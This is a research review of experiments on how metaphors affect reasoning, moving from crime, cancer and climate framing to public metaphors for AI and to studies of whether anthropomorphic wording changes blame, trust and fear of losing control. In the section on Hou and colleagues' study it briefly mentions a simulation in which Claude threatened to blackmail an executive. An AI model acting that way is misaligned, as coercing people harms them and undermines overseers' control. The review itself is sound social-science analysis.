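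In the two experiments where a single word made a difference, 63% of answers from Democrats and independents matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 49% of answers from Republicans. Chance alone would produce about 50%, so there is no sign that the metaphor influenced Republicans, although only 85 took part. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), gave participants a list of policies to choose from and found that the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it.

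### The replication dispute

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that comparing the effects of describing crime as a beast with those of describing it as a virus cannot show whether either metaphor changes what people would otherwise think. They added a third version that simply called crime a "problem". They also suspected that phrases such as "defense systems" contributed to the effect, so they wrote versions without them. In the first two of their four experiments, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, people ranked five policies before and after reading.

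None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor. The largest, with 1,026 Americans, counted how many of each person's top two policies involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 among people who read about crime as a beast, 1.09 for a virus and 1.10 for a plain "problem". But in the American experiment that measured opinions before and after, reading about crime raised the average from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever version people read.

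In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky blamed the classification of one of the five policies, developing neighbourhood watch programmes and doing more community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because people in 2011 rated it slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but a new group in 2014 rated it closer to reform. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform and reanalysed part of Steen's largest experiment together with data from 526 new participants. With this change, 34.0% of people who read about crime as a beast chose enforcement first, compared with 29.6% of those who read about it as a virus.

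That gap is weak evidence. Among 876 people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The observed gap reached statistical significance only in a model that also accounted for age, sex and politics, and that model's figures imply an effect among women and almost none among men. Before the options were grouped into categories, though, the two groups' choices differed by more than chance would explain, mainly because 32% of the virus group chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20% of the beast group.

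A cleaner test in the same paper dropped the disputed policy and offered 521 people a choice between more street patrols and better schooling. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group, a difference that is barely statistically significant. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also reproduced the original effect. The metaphor probably does change some people's answers about crime, but the later American results suggest a gap of roughly five to eight percentage points rather than eighteen.

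The two sides also disagreed about what to compare a metaphor with. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued that no wording is neutral, and showed that people thought "problem" made crime sound much less serious than "beast" or "virus" did. If "beast" and "problem" had produced different answers, the cause might have been this difference in seriousness rather than the metaphor. This is a fair objection to using "problem" to isolate the effect of metaphor. But a journalist deciding whether to write "beast" needs to know how its effect compares with that of ordinary wording, which Steen and colleagues tested. The same difficulty arises with AI, because "system", "program" and "model" all have their own associations.

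### Cancer as an enemy, climate change as a war

The tool metaphor may keep people from thinking of a remedy, such as checking what a system's training rewarded. Research on cancer offers the closest parallel. People often talk about fighting cancer, but much of prevention involves limiting oneself, such as by drinking less alcohol. Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *The war on prevention*, reasoned that people do not associate fighting an enemy with limiting themselves. They gave participants health messages that differed by only a few words, and some of the messages presented cancer as an enemy.

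Describing cancer as an enemy made people less likely to think of certain preventive behaviours and less willing to adopt those that involve limiting themselves. In an interview with Cancer Today, Hauser gave avoiding red meat, alcohol and high-calorie food as examples, and said that changing five key words in a paragraph, such as "hostile", was enough to produce the effect. Hauser also described these as small studies. They measured what people intended to eat and drink, not what they later did.

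The metaphor only had to make people less likely to think of eating less red meat, not persuade them that it was useless. Similarly, someone who pictures AI as a tool might agree that developers should examine how training produced a system's goals if anyone suggested it, but never think of it on their own. A survey that asks people to rate a list of possible safeguards could miss this effect, because the list reminds them of safeguards they might not have thought of themselves.

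Hostile metaphors can also encourage prevention. Hauser and Schwarz (2020) cite research in which describing the sun as hostile made people more willing to wear sunblock, particularly if they feared hostility. Wearing sunblock fits the metaphor because it puts up a barrier against an attacker, which giving up steak does not do.

A war metaphor made climate change seem more urgent and risky than a race metaphor did in a study published in 2017 and described in The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*. The psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock had 3,000 Americans read one of three versions of a short fictional news article. One version described a "war against" climate change, another described a "race against" it, and the third simply called it an issue. People who read about a war were also more willing than those who read about a race to increase their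 efforts to conserve resources. Answers to the plain version tended to fall in between. It made no difference whether the article's targets for cutting emissions lay in the near or the distant future.

This is hard to reconcile with the cancer results, because conserving resources often means limiting oneself too. Perhaps war reminds people of rationing as well as attack, but the experiment did not test that. In *War metaphors in public discourse*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2018) conclude that the same war metaphor can help or harm depending on its context, and that blanket advice for or against it is misguided.

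The climate experiment also shows that a metaphor can change how alarmed people are without changing what they think the danger is. Someone who reads that an AI system has "gone rogue" might want stricter oversight simply because the phrase sounds urgent, without knowing any better whether the danger comes from the system or from the people using it.

### How many people answer differently

The most relevant meta-analysis combines 91 experiments on political topics that appeared between 2000 and 2017, with 34,783 participants in total. Each experiment compared a metaphorical text with a non-metaphorical one, so the analysis includes Steen's experiments but not the 2011 beast and virus studies. The average effect size, d, was 0.11, where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

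A rough conversion makes this easier to picture. Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that, without the metaphor, people would split evenly on a yes-or-no question. Then:

extra people per hundred who give the answer the metaphor favours = 100 × (Φ(d) − 0.5)

Here Φ(d) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d. For d = 0.11 it is 0.544, so about 4 people in every 100 would answer differently. This is a net figure, since a metaphor might push some people one way and fewer the other. The figure is lower if opinion is already lopsided.

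| Effect of metaphorical texts | d | Extra people per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All 91 experiments | 0.11 | 4 |
| Metaphorical words | 0.04 | 2 |
| Metaphorical concepts | 0.22 | 9 |
| Metaphorical words, effect on beliefs | 0.27 | 11 |
| Metaphorical words, effect on attitudes | 0.03 | 1 |

Experiments on "metaphorical words" changed particular expressions, such as by writing that politicians "attack" a proposal. Experiments on "metaphorical concepts" built a whole account around a comparison, such as by reporting an election as a contest of tactics, with or without military vocabulary. Metaphorical concepts had more effect, but they also change more of the text, so some of the difference may come from other information in the text rather than from the metaphor.

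If AI resembles the political topics in these experiments, changing the metaphor should alter people's beliefs about how AI will fail more than their attitudes about how much oversight they want. The estimate for beliefs is imprecise, however. It comes from 16 experiments, with a plausible range of about 2 to 18 people in a hundred. The analysis found no clear effect of either kind of metaphor on intentions to act.

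Meta-analyses not limited to politics give similar averages. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found a correlation of 0.07 between metaphorical wording and attitude change, and a later analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09 with persuasion. By the same rough conversion, these come to 6 and 7 people in a hundred. The true figures may be lower, because smaller studies in the political analysis tended to report larger effects, a common sign that researchers publish striking results more readily than dull ones.

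### When metaphors matter most

An average of 4 in a hundred could combine strong effects in some conditions with none in others. Sopory and Dillard found that the correlation rose to 0.42, which would be about 32 people in a hundred, when a message used a single new metaphor, early on, for a familiar subject. "Tool" and "agent" are not new metaphors for AI. An experimenter's wording doesn't come first either, because most participants will already have met AI in films, in the news or on their phones. One word in a paragraph should therefore have less effect than the ideas about AI they already have.

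Researchers disagree about whether people's ignorance of AI should make them easier to sway with metaphors. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject, and that their own participants may have understood crime well enough without one. By that reasoning, metaphors for AI should have larger effects. But Sopory and Dillard found that metaphors worked best for familiar subjects. How settled people's opinions are probably predicts their response better than how much they know. People who have already decided that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is hype, should respond less to a new metaphor than people who have never thought about it.

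A metaphor also needs a clear implication. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people to match policies to the two crime metaphors, people agreed more about which policies fit the beast than about which fit the virus, perhaps because we also talk of fighting viruses. The servant metaphor for AI is even more ambiguous, because a servant can be obedient or rebellious. An experiment that called AI a servant might find no average effect even if the word influenced every reader.

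Metaphors seem to influence people's choices more when the answer options continue them. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, review an experiment that described deadlock in the US Congress as either theatre or war. Participants then chose between limiting media coverage of politicians and making politicians acknowledge their shared obligations. The remedy that fitted the metaphor had a 7.8% advantage when the remedies were worded plainly, and 13.4% when they continued the metaphor, as in closing "the curtain on the saga". The larger figure is hard to interpret, because some people may simply have picked the answer that sounded like the question. An AI survey would run the same risk if it described a system as "rogue" and then offered the option to "rein it in".

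Stronger language is not always more persuasive. Flusberg and colleagues also describe a study in which a far-right message that called immigration a plague made readers more favourable to immigration. Experiments may still understate the political effects of metaphors because they often test mild ones. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, found that scholars who analyse political language typically study more negative and extreme metaphors than experimenters do.

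Detecting small effects also requires large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a text, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each group, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. They would need about 1,300 people per group for the average political metaphor and about 10,000 for a change of words alone. An experiment that described AI as a "tool" to 200 people and as an "agent" to another 200 would usually miss effects of this size, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the words have no effect.

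## The metaphors people give for AI

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people for their own metaphors for AI. An experimenter who instead supplies a metaphor, such as "tool", may be giving it to readers who already think of AI as something else. Between May 2023 and August 2024, with some gaps, the team recruited 12,933 Americans, about 1,000 a month, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had participants complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". The researchers told participants they were interested in how people were thinking, not in accuracy.

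The survey blocked copying and pasting because some people who take surveys for money get a chatbot to answer for them. The researchers also asked ChatGPT the question 100 times and discarded 276 answers that closely resembled its replies. They ended up with 11,790 valid metaphors.

Cheng and colleagues' sample was younger and better educated than American adults as a whole, although they describe it as nationally representative. People aged 65 or over made up at most 2.7% of participants in any month, but they are more than a fifth of American adults. About two-thirds of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with a little over a third of American adults.

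### From 11,790 answers to 20 metaphors

The researchers sorted the answers partly by computer and partly by hand:

1. A language model converted each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings got similar lists. A second program shortened each list to 20 numbers.
2. A clustering program put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups and left out the rest.
3. The researchers merged groups that had a theme in common, which reduced the 50 groups to 20. For example, they combined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients, and named the result "synthesizer".
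4. They compared each leftover answer with the average of each group, and added it to the closest group if the match was good enough.

This placed 10,629 answers in one of the 20 groups. The other 1,161, about one in ten, fitted none of them.

| Metaphor | Answers | Share | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 1,233 | 10% | No clear change |
| Brain | 1,187 | 10% | No clear change |
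| Search engine | 1,029 | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 941 | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 886 | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 858 | 7% | Fell |
| Library | 610 | 5% | Unclear |
| Future shaper | 581 | 5% | No clear change |
| Genie | 498 | 4% | No clear change |
| Mirror | 419 | 4% | Fell |
| Child | 419 | 4% | Rose |
| Synthesizer | 411 | 3% | Fell |
| Teacher | 356 | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 286 | 2% | Rose |
| Lifeform | 229 | 2% | No clear change |
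| Animal | 210 | 2% | No clear change |
| Unexplored realm | 200 | 2% | No clear change |
| God | 141 | 1% | Rose |
| Folklore figure | 78 | 1% | No clear change |
| Thief | 57 | 0.5% | No clear change |

The trends come from correlations between each metaphor's share and time, which show how steadily a share rose or fell but not by how much. Cheng and colleagues list a positive correlation for "mirror" in one place but write elsewhere that its share fell. A fall fits their other results better. Their figures for "library" conflict in a similar way.

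The counts are approximate because some groups are broader than their names suggest. For example, "unexplored realm" includes a tsunami, and "computer" includes an answer that compares AI to a substitute teacher.

### Sorting the answers into tools, servants, oracles, minds and agents

Cheng and colleagues did not sort their 20 groups into the five metaphors of tool, servant, oracle, substitute mind and agent, so the grouping that follows is not theirs. One reasonable version counts search engines, computers and libraries as tools:

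1,233 + 1,029 + 858 + 610 = 3,730 answers, or about 32% of 11,790

Tools are by far the most common metaphor in this count. "Brain", the group closest to the substitute mind, makes up 10% of the answers, and "assistant", the group closest to the servant, makes up 8%. Genies, gods and folklore figures, which could be counted as oracles, make up about 6% (717 answers).

Their lead depends on how one classifies libraries and search engines, though. People consult both for answers, much as they once consulted the oracle at Delphi, and one participant compared AI to a librarian who could recite information about every book on the shelves. Genies are also hard to classify because they carry out orders rather than answer questions as fortune tellers do.

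| Metaphor | Broad definition of a tool | Narrow definition of a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 32% (tool, search engine, computer, library) | 18% (tool, computer) |
| Oracle | 6% (genie, god, folklore figure) | 19% (search engine, library, teacher, god, folklore figure) |
| Servant | 8% (assistant) | 12% (assistant, genie) |
| Substitute mind | 10% (brain) | 16% (brain, child, friend) |
| Agent | 2% (lifeform) | 9% (lifeform, robot) |

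With the narrow definition, the oracle metaphor is about as common as the tool metaphor. This matters for predicting what people fear, because the tool metaphor suggests problems with careless or malicious users, while the oracle metaphor suggests overreliance.

The "lifeform" group comes closest to consisting only of agents with their own goals, since Cheng and colleagues define a lifeform as something that can grow by itself, potentially beyond human control. But one person in that group compared AI to a bonsai tree, which cannot outgrow its pot and needs someone to prune it. The "robot" answers range from the Terminator to the machines that fill Amazon orders, and one person chose the film robot Wall-E, "trying very hard to do the right thing". So 9% is a generous estimate for metaphors that describe AI as an agent with its own goals.

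Some "assistant" answers also resemble the agent metaphor, because they mention delegating tasks. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) cites a classification of AI's roles at work in which an assistant has a lot of autonomy and a servant has little. But none of the assistants in the published examples has goals that differ from its employer's.

The survey had no question about how AI might fail, but some people mentioned failures in the reasons they gave. One compared AI to a hammer that can build or destroy, which suggests misuse. Another compared it to a maid who needs someone to oversee the work and check its accuracy. A third described something close to misalignment by choosing the genie in *Aladdin*, which "does what it is told no matter the consequences". A fourth compared AI to the Antichrist and expected it to become an overlord, making decisions that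 are "not best for us".

One answer compares AI to a dog, because you train it and "it does what it thinks you want it to do". This is a fairly good description of a system that learns to do what its grader rewards. It also shows that some people think of the trained-animal metaphor without prompting.

The researchers chose which of these examples to print, so they cannot show how common each fear is. But Cheng and colleagues have published the full set of answers, so someone could count how often people who chose each metaphor mentioned bad users, mistakes or a system with its own aims in their reasons. That would address the link between metaphor and expected failure much more directly than the published analysis does.

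### More human and warmer, but less competent

Cheng and colleagues also scored each answer on how human-like, warm and competent it made AI seem. For human-likeness, they hid the word "AI" (or "it") in the answer and had a language model estimate which pronoun was likely to fill the gap:

human-likeness = log [(probability of "he" + probability of "she") ÷ probability of "it"]

A metaphor that scores above zero counts as human-like. "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so the metaphor of AI as a teacher counts as human-like. But someone who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it knows a lot.

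To score warmth, the researchers took words that earlier research had linked to warmth or coldness. They averaged the lists of numbers representing the warm words and subtracted the average for the cold words, which gives a direction from cold to warm. An answer scores between −1 and 1, depending on how closely its own list of numbers aligns with that direction. They scored competence the same way.

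All 20 metaphors had positive average scores for competence, and all but "thief" had positive average scores for warmth. But an answer that expresses fear can still score as warm, as it did when one participant compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but may suddenly bite. The scores therefore may not distinguish people who expect a friendly system to turn on them from people who have no such worry.

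During the survey, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Angela Lee, one of the researchers, says in Fortune (2025) that people are starting to see AI less as powerful "computers" or "search engines" and more as friendly, human-like "assistants".

The average competence score fell while AI models improved a great deal, but people were not necessarily disappointed. "Computer", "search engine" and "synthesizer" were among the four metaphors with the highest competence scores, and their use declined more steadily than that of any others. If people compare AI to an assistant instead of a computer, the average falls even if they are just as impressed as before. Different people also took part each month, so the survey cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

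Metaphors also differed between demographic groups. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to compare AI to a robot or a genie, while men were more likely to choose a teacher, a search engine or a computer. Non-white participants chose a genie or a god more often than white participants, who more often chose a search engine. People over 38 were more likely to choose a friend, while younger people more often chose a search engine, a genie, a mirror, an animal or a child.

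These differences show that human-like metaphors do not always go with trust. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less. Non-white and older participants also gave more human-like metaphors than white and younger participants, respectively, but they trusted AI more. Trust presumably depends on whether the human-like metaphor is friendly or threatening, such as a friend or the Terminator. The age result conflicts with earlier research, which found less trust among older people, and the study had too few participants over 65 to tell us much about the elderly.

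### What metaphors predict about trust

After giving their metaphors, participants rated how much they agreed with three statements about trust: that AI will produce accurate output, have a positive effect on most people, and be safe and secure to use. They also rated how willing they were to use AI in five ways, such as depending on its decisions or sharing their feelings with it. Cheng and colleagues then built a statistical model in three stages and measured how much of the variation between people it explained at each stage.

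| Information in the model | Trust | Willingness to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity, date and use of AI tools | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Also which of the 20 metaphors the person gave | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Also human-likeness, warmth and competence | 0.21 | 0.18 |

A value of 1 would mean the model predicted everyone's answers perfectly. About four-fifths of the variation remains unexplained, so Cheng and colleagues seem too generous in calling metaphors and perceptions strong predictors. Knowing which metaphor a person gave added only 0.03 to the value for trust.

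Most of the remaining improvement came from warmth and competence, and part of this improvement may be circular. Someone who likes AI is more likely to call it "a wise old friend" and to say it is safe, so both answers may reflect a single attitude. The metaphor question also came first, so people may have tried to keep their later answers consistent with it.

After controlling for the other variables in the model, people who described AI as a "thief" scored about 0.6 points lower on the five-point trust scale. "Brain" and "god" were associated with slightly more trust. "Tool", the most common metaphor, made no detectable difference to trust or willingness to use AI.

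None of this measures how much oversight people want. Someone can trust lifts and still want inspectors to check them every year. Low trust also doesn't show which failure a person expects, because someone who doubts that AI will be safe may expect hackers, wrong answers or a revolt. The survey ended in August 2024, when most people who used AI were asking a chatbot questions and AI agents were not yet widely used.

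### Newer surveys and other countries

More recent American data give little sign that agents have changed what people picture when they think of AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots came first with 29%, followed by robots and science fiction with 8%, while search engines had 3%. Agents were not among the categories that reached 3%. However, the chatbot category included anyone who named a chatbot brand, even if they used it to carry out whole tasks. The answers also don't show which metaphor people use, since someone who thinks of ChatGPT may picture it as a tool or as a mind.

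People's metaphors for AI probably depend on what they use it for. *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* covers 332 students with an average age of 15.6. Of their metaphors for generative AI, 18.4% were books, libraries and other sources of knowledge, 17.8% were humans and brains, 12.3% were teachers and 12.0% were assistants. Sources of knowledge and teachers together made up 31%, compared with about 8% for "library" and "teacher" in the survey by Cheng and colleagues. The higher share makes sense for students who encounter AI mainly through homework.

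Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* (2025) describes similar research from Asia. Chinese learners of English compared generative AI to people, tools, brains, food and medicine, among other things, and some worried about relying on it too much and losing the ability to think critically. Vietnamese teachers called it a "magic key", a "diligent assistant" and a "double-edged sword". These are small studies of education, so they cannot show how people in China or Vietnam generally see AI.

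Blog posts contain a clearer link between a metaphor and misalignment. *Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse* (Esbrí-Blasco, 2024) quotes a blogger who describes AI as a slave that people order about and expect to obey, and who then worries about AI slaves "developing their own will and misaligning their goals with ours". The study cannot show how common such fears are, because Esbrí-Blasco chose metaphors for their vividness and left out "AI is a tool" as too general.

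People who use AI for company choose more intimate comparisons. *Frictionless Love* (2026) examines the roles AI companions play and their links to behavioural addiction. It uses a language model to turn Reddit posts into sentences of the form "AI is like … because …", and one of its examples compares AI to a boyfriend. In Imagining the Digital Future's *From the 2026 survey* (2026), which covers attitudes to AI companions, a participant writes that AI "is like a friend because it understands me". But the survey had just asked whether people considered AI a friend, so the comparison was not entirely the participant's own.

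Academic metaphors for AI have become more critical. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (Making Science Public, 2025), the linguist Brigitte Nerlich compares two lists she made with the help of the AI model Claude. The first, from August 2024, includes crystal balls, oracles and digital assistants. The second, drawn from academic work published mainly in 2025, includes funhouse mirrors, snake oil and a doomsday machine that nobody can stop. Nerlich argues that the earlier metaphors were about what AI does for individuals, who are then responsible for using it wisely, while the later ones are about its effects on society, which call for policy.

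If the public also adopted the later metaphors, demand for oversight might grow. But the earlier metaphors came mainly from technology companies and enthusiasts, and the later ones mainly from critical scholars and teachers. Much of the shift may therefore reflect a change in who was speaking rather than in anyone's views.

Anthis and colleagues studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found that people disagree about whether AI is a passive tool or something like a human mind, and separately about whether experts design its abilities from the top down or those abilities emerge as developers train systems with more and more computing power. A person could call AI a tool and still believe that it picks up habits nobody planned, and that belief may affect whether they expect misalignment more than the word "tool"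 does. Of the 20 metaphors in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, "child" and "animal" come closest to expressing this belief, and together they account for about 5% of the answers.

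## Experiments that change the wording of AI descriptions

No published experiment appears to have described AI to some people as a tool and to others as a servant, an oracle, a mind or an agent, and then asked which failures they expected. In several similar experiments, researchers keep the facts about a system the same, change the words that describe it, and measure whom people blame, how much they trust the system or how much they fear losing control of it. These answers are only indirect evidence about expected failures. For example, someone who blames the user may be thinking of misuse, or may believe that users should check an AI system's work.

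Most of these experiments test the claim that describing AI in human terms makes people trust it too much and distracts them from the companies behind it. The claim appears in Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) and elsewhere.

### Blame for a painting and a bad cure

In 2018, the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that a group of Parisian artists had produced with machine learning, for $432,500. Christie's said in its publicity that an AI had created the portrait. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this case, with about 320 participants. They read a story that described the AI either as a tool used by a human artist or as an artist in its own right. In the story, the picture either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to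 a fine. Participants then rated how responsible the AI and each person in the story were, and divided $400,000 of payments or fines among the people in the story.

Readers of the agent version held the AI more responsible than readers of the tool version, with an effect size (d) of about 0.3, converted from the published test results. They held the human artist less responsible (about 0.4) and the technologist who created the learning algorithm more responsible (also about 0.4). Readers divided the money in the same pattern, with somewhat larger effects. Whether the story ended in a sale or a fine made no clear difference to these results.

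Agent wording therefore moved blame from the person using the system to the system and the person who built it. This fits the two metaphors, since people usually blame the user when a tool does harm. It only partly supports the critics of human-like language, because the developer got more blame, not less. But the two versions may have differed in more than wording, since a reader told that the AI is the artist can reasonably conclude that the human did less of the work.

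Petersen and Almor (2025) report a different result for developers in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. They had 122 students read about Dr. A.I., a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several people who followed the advice were hospitalized, and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company that made it and the patients were, and then rated their own experience with AI.

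Students with little experience of AI blamed it more in the agent version than in the instrument version, while more experienced students did not. Petersen and Almor suggest that experienced people already have a mental model of AI and so have less need to take one from the text. They also report that students at every level of experience blamed the company less in the agent version. This would confirm one of the critics' main worries, but the average ratings do not show it.

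| Average responsibility rating | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor warn against relying on these averages, because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They rely instead on statistical models that use only the order of the ratings. In those models, the effect of the version is negative and its interaction with experience is positive, for both the AI and the company. Petersen and Almor take the AI result to mean that inexperienced students blamed the AI more in the agent version. If they coded the versions the same way for the company, inexperienced students must have blamed the company more in that version too, which would agree with the averages. This study is therefore weak evidence that agent wording protects companies.

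The two versions also differ in substance, since only the agent version describes the system as having made an error. Experience mattered much more than wording. The least experienced quarter of the students rated the AI 59.6 on average, while the most experienced quarter rated it 33.8.

Calling an AI system an employee may affect how people supervise it. ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) describes research by Wiles in which people felt less responsible for an AI tool's output when the researchers presented the tool as an employee. They were also 44% more likely to send its questionable work to a manager for review instead of trusting their own corrections. This is one of the few results about oversight. The 44% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% of people to about 14%, or from 50% to 72%. Another workplace study, *What’s in a Name?* (2026), compares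 AI in the roles of "teammate", "support" and "tool", but it measures how readily people accept the system, not what they expect to go wrong.

### Five packets of reading

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked about a wider range of worries. They collected 900 responses from people in the United States between January and May 2026, and kept the 815 from people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about what they had read. They excluded anyone with a degree in computer science or a related field, and anyone who had taken a course on AI.

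Each person read one of five packets, each containing seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Two packets were about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two were about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films on Netflix. For each subject, one packet used human-like language and the other avoided it. For instance, the human-like packet on language models stated that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the plain packet had "the mechanisms behind them". The plain packets also tended to attribute actions to people, describing companies as using recommendation systems to make predictions instead of describing the systems as making predictions themselves.

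This comes close to comparing the mind and agent metaphors with the tool metaphor. For language models, 175 people read the human-like packet and 162 read the plain one. For recommendation systems, 191 read the human-like packet and 190 read the plain one.

The fifth packet, which 97 people read, warned explicitly about the dangers of AI. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all.

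People answered five groups of questions before and after reading:

- They read short stories about harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most to least responsible.
- They said how far they agreed with statements about loss of control, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced AI systems.
- They said whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company, and whether they would want an AI doctor or teacher.
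- They judged how far testing an AI system can prevent various problems, such as harmful use or unexpected outcomes.
- They said whether AI's effect on society is positive or negative.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary significance tests, can provide evidence that a change of wording has no effect. A Bayes factor of 7 for "no effect" means that the data fit "no effect" seven times better than "some effect". They count a factor below 3 as inconclusive, 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and above 10 as strong. The factors in this table favour "no effect" unless marked otherwise.

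| Outcome | Wording, both subjects | Wording, language models | Wording, recommendation systems | Warning packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| AI's responsibility | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss of control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Replacement of workers, combined | 9.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Safety testing | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 37 for a change |
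| Effect on society | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 147,324 for a change |

With both subjects combined, the results favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. Human-like language had little or no immediate effect on whom people blamed, how much they feared losing control or how much faith they had in safety testing.

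The result is less clear for language models alone, the subject that matters more for fears about AI today. Agreement with the loss-of-control statements fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale among people who read the human-like packet and by 0.41 among those who read the plain one. Human-like wording may have left people slightly more worried, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. For recommendation systems, the gap was about half as large and in the opposite direction.

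Agreement fell in all five groups because people judged different statements before and after the reading. The earlier statements were fairly mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones were stronger, such as that humans may be unable to control harmful AI. The fall is therefore not evidence that the reading reassured anyone, and only the differences between groups are informative.

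Those differences suggest that the subject of a text matters more than its wording. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems, a gap of 0.37. Averaged over both subjects, the gap between human-like and plain wording was only about 0.03. People can presumably imagine losing control of a chatbot more easily than losing control of a list of suggested films. Two people who both call AI a tool might disagree about its dangers because one is thinking of ChatGPT and the other of Netflix.

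The same problem affects the result for the warning packet. Its factor of 1.5 for loss of control is inconclusive, but it comes from comparing the same readers' answers to different statements before and after reading. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among these readers, the least of the five groups. A rough calculation from the published averages and p-values suggests that chance would produce a gap this large between this group and the readers of the language-model packets only about one time in forty. The warning probably increased fear of losing control, though by much less than a point.

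The warning had clearer effects on two other outcomes. People became less positive about AI's effect on society, measured with the same question before and after the warning, and less confident in safety testing. Lower confidence in testing does not imply a preference for more or less oversight, because someone who thinks the tests do not work might want better ones, want to ban the most capable systems, or conclude that oversight is hopeless.

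Hou and colleagues also had people describe a picture of a chatbot conversation, and used a language model to count the human-like phrases in the descriptions. They report "strong evidence" that people used more of these phrases after reading the warning packet. But the reported Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds, so either the number or the label is wrong. For the language-model packets, they found strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 18) that the packet's wording did not affect people's own.

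Even this study did not ask people which failures they expect. In most of its stories about harm, an AI system makes a mistake and someone relies on it, and in the rest someone uses AI to spread false news. The stories cover malfunction, overreliance and misuse, but not misalignment. Readers of the warning packet had just learned about a model that used blackmail, but they had no similar case to judge.

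### Effects too small to detect

Rearranging the rule that a study needs roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each group shows how small an effect each of these experiments could detect:

smallest effect a study will probably detect = 4 ÷ √(people per group)

The last column uses the same rough conversion as for the political metaphors.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect (d) | Extra people per 100 |
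|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, both subjects | About 360 | 0.21 | 8 |
| Hou and colleagues, language models | About 170 | 0.31 | 12 |
| Epstein and colleagues | About 160 | 0.32 | 12 |
| Petersen and Almor | About 60 | 0.52 | 20 |

Metaphors in experiments on politics have an average effect of 0.11. If human-like wording had the same effect on views of AI, a study the size of Hou and colleagues' would detect it only about three times in ten, even with both subjects combined.

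Bayes factors do not remove this limitation, because they compare "no effect" with an assumption about how large a real effect would be. For five-point questions, Hou and colleagues assumed effects of around half a point in either direction, which they call small but meaningful. For the loss-of-control questions, half a point is large, about 0.7 of the spread in how much people's scores changed. Assuming effects of about 0.11 instead lowers the combined Bayes factor for loss of control from 7.1 to roughly 1.5, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The study is good evidence against large immediate effects of wording, but it cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

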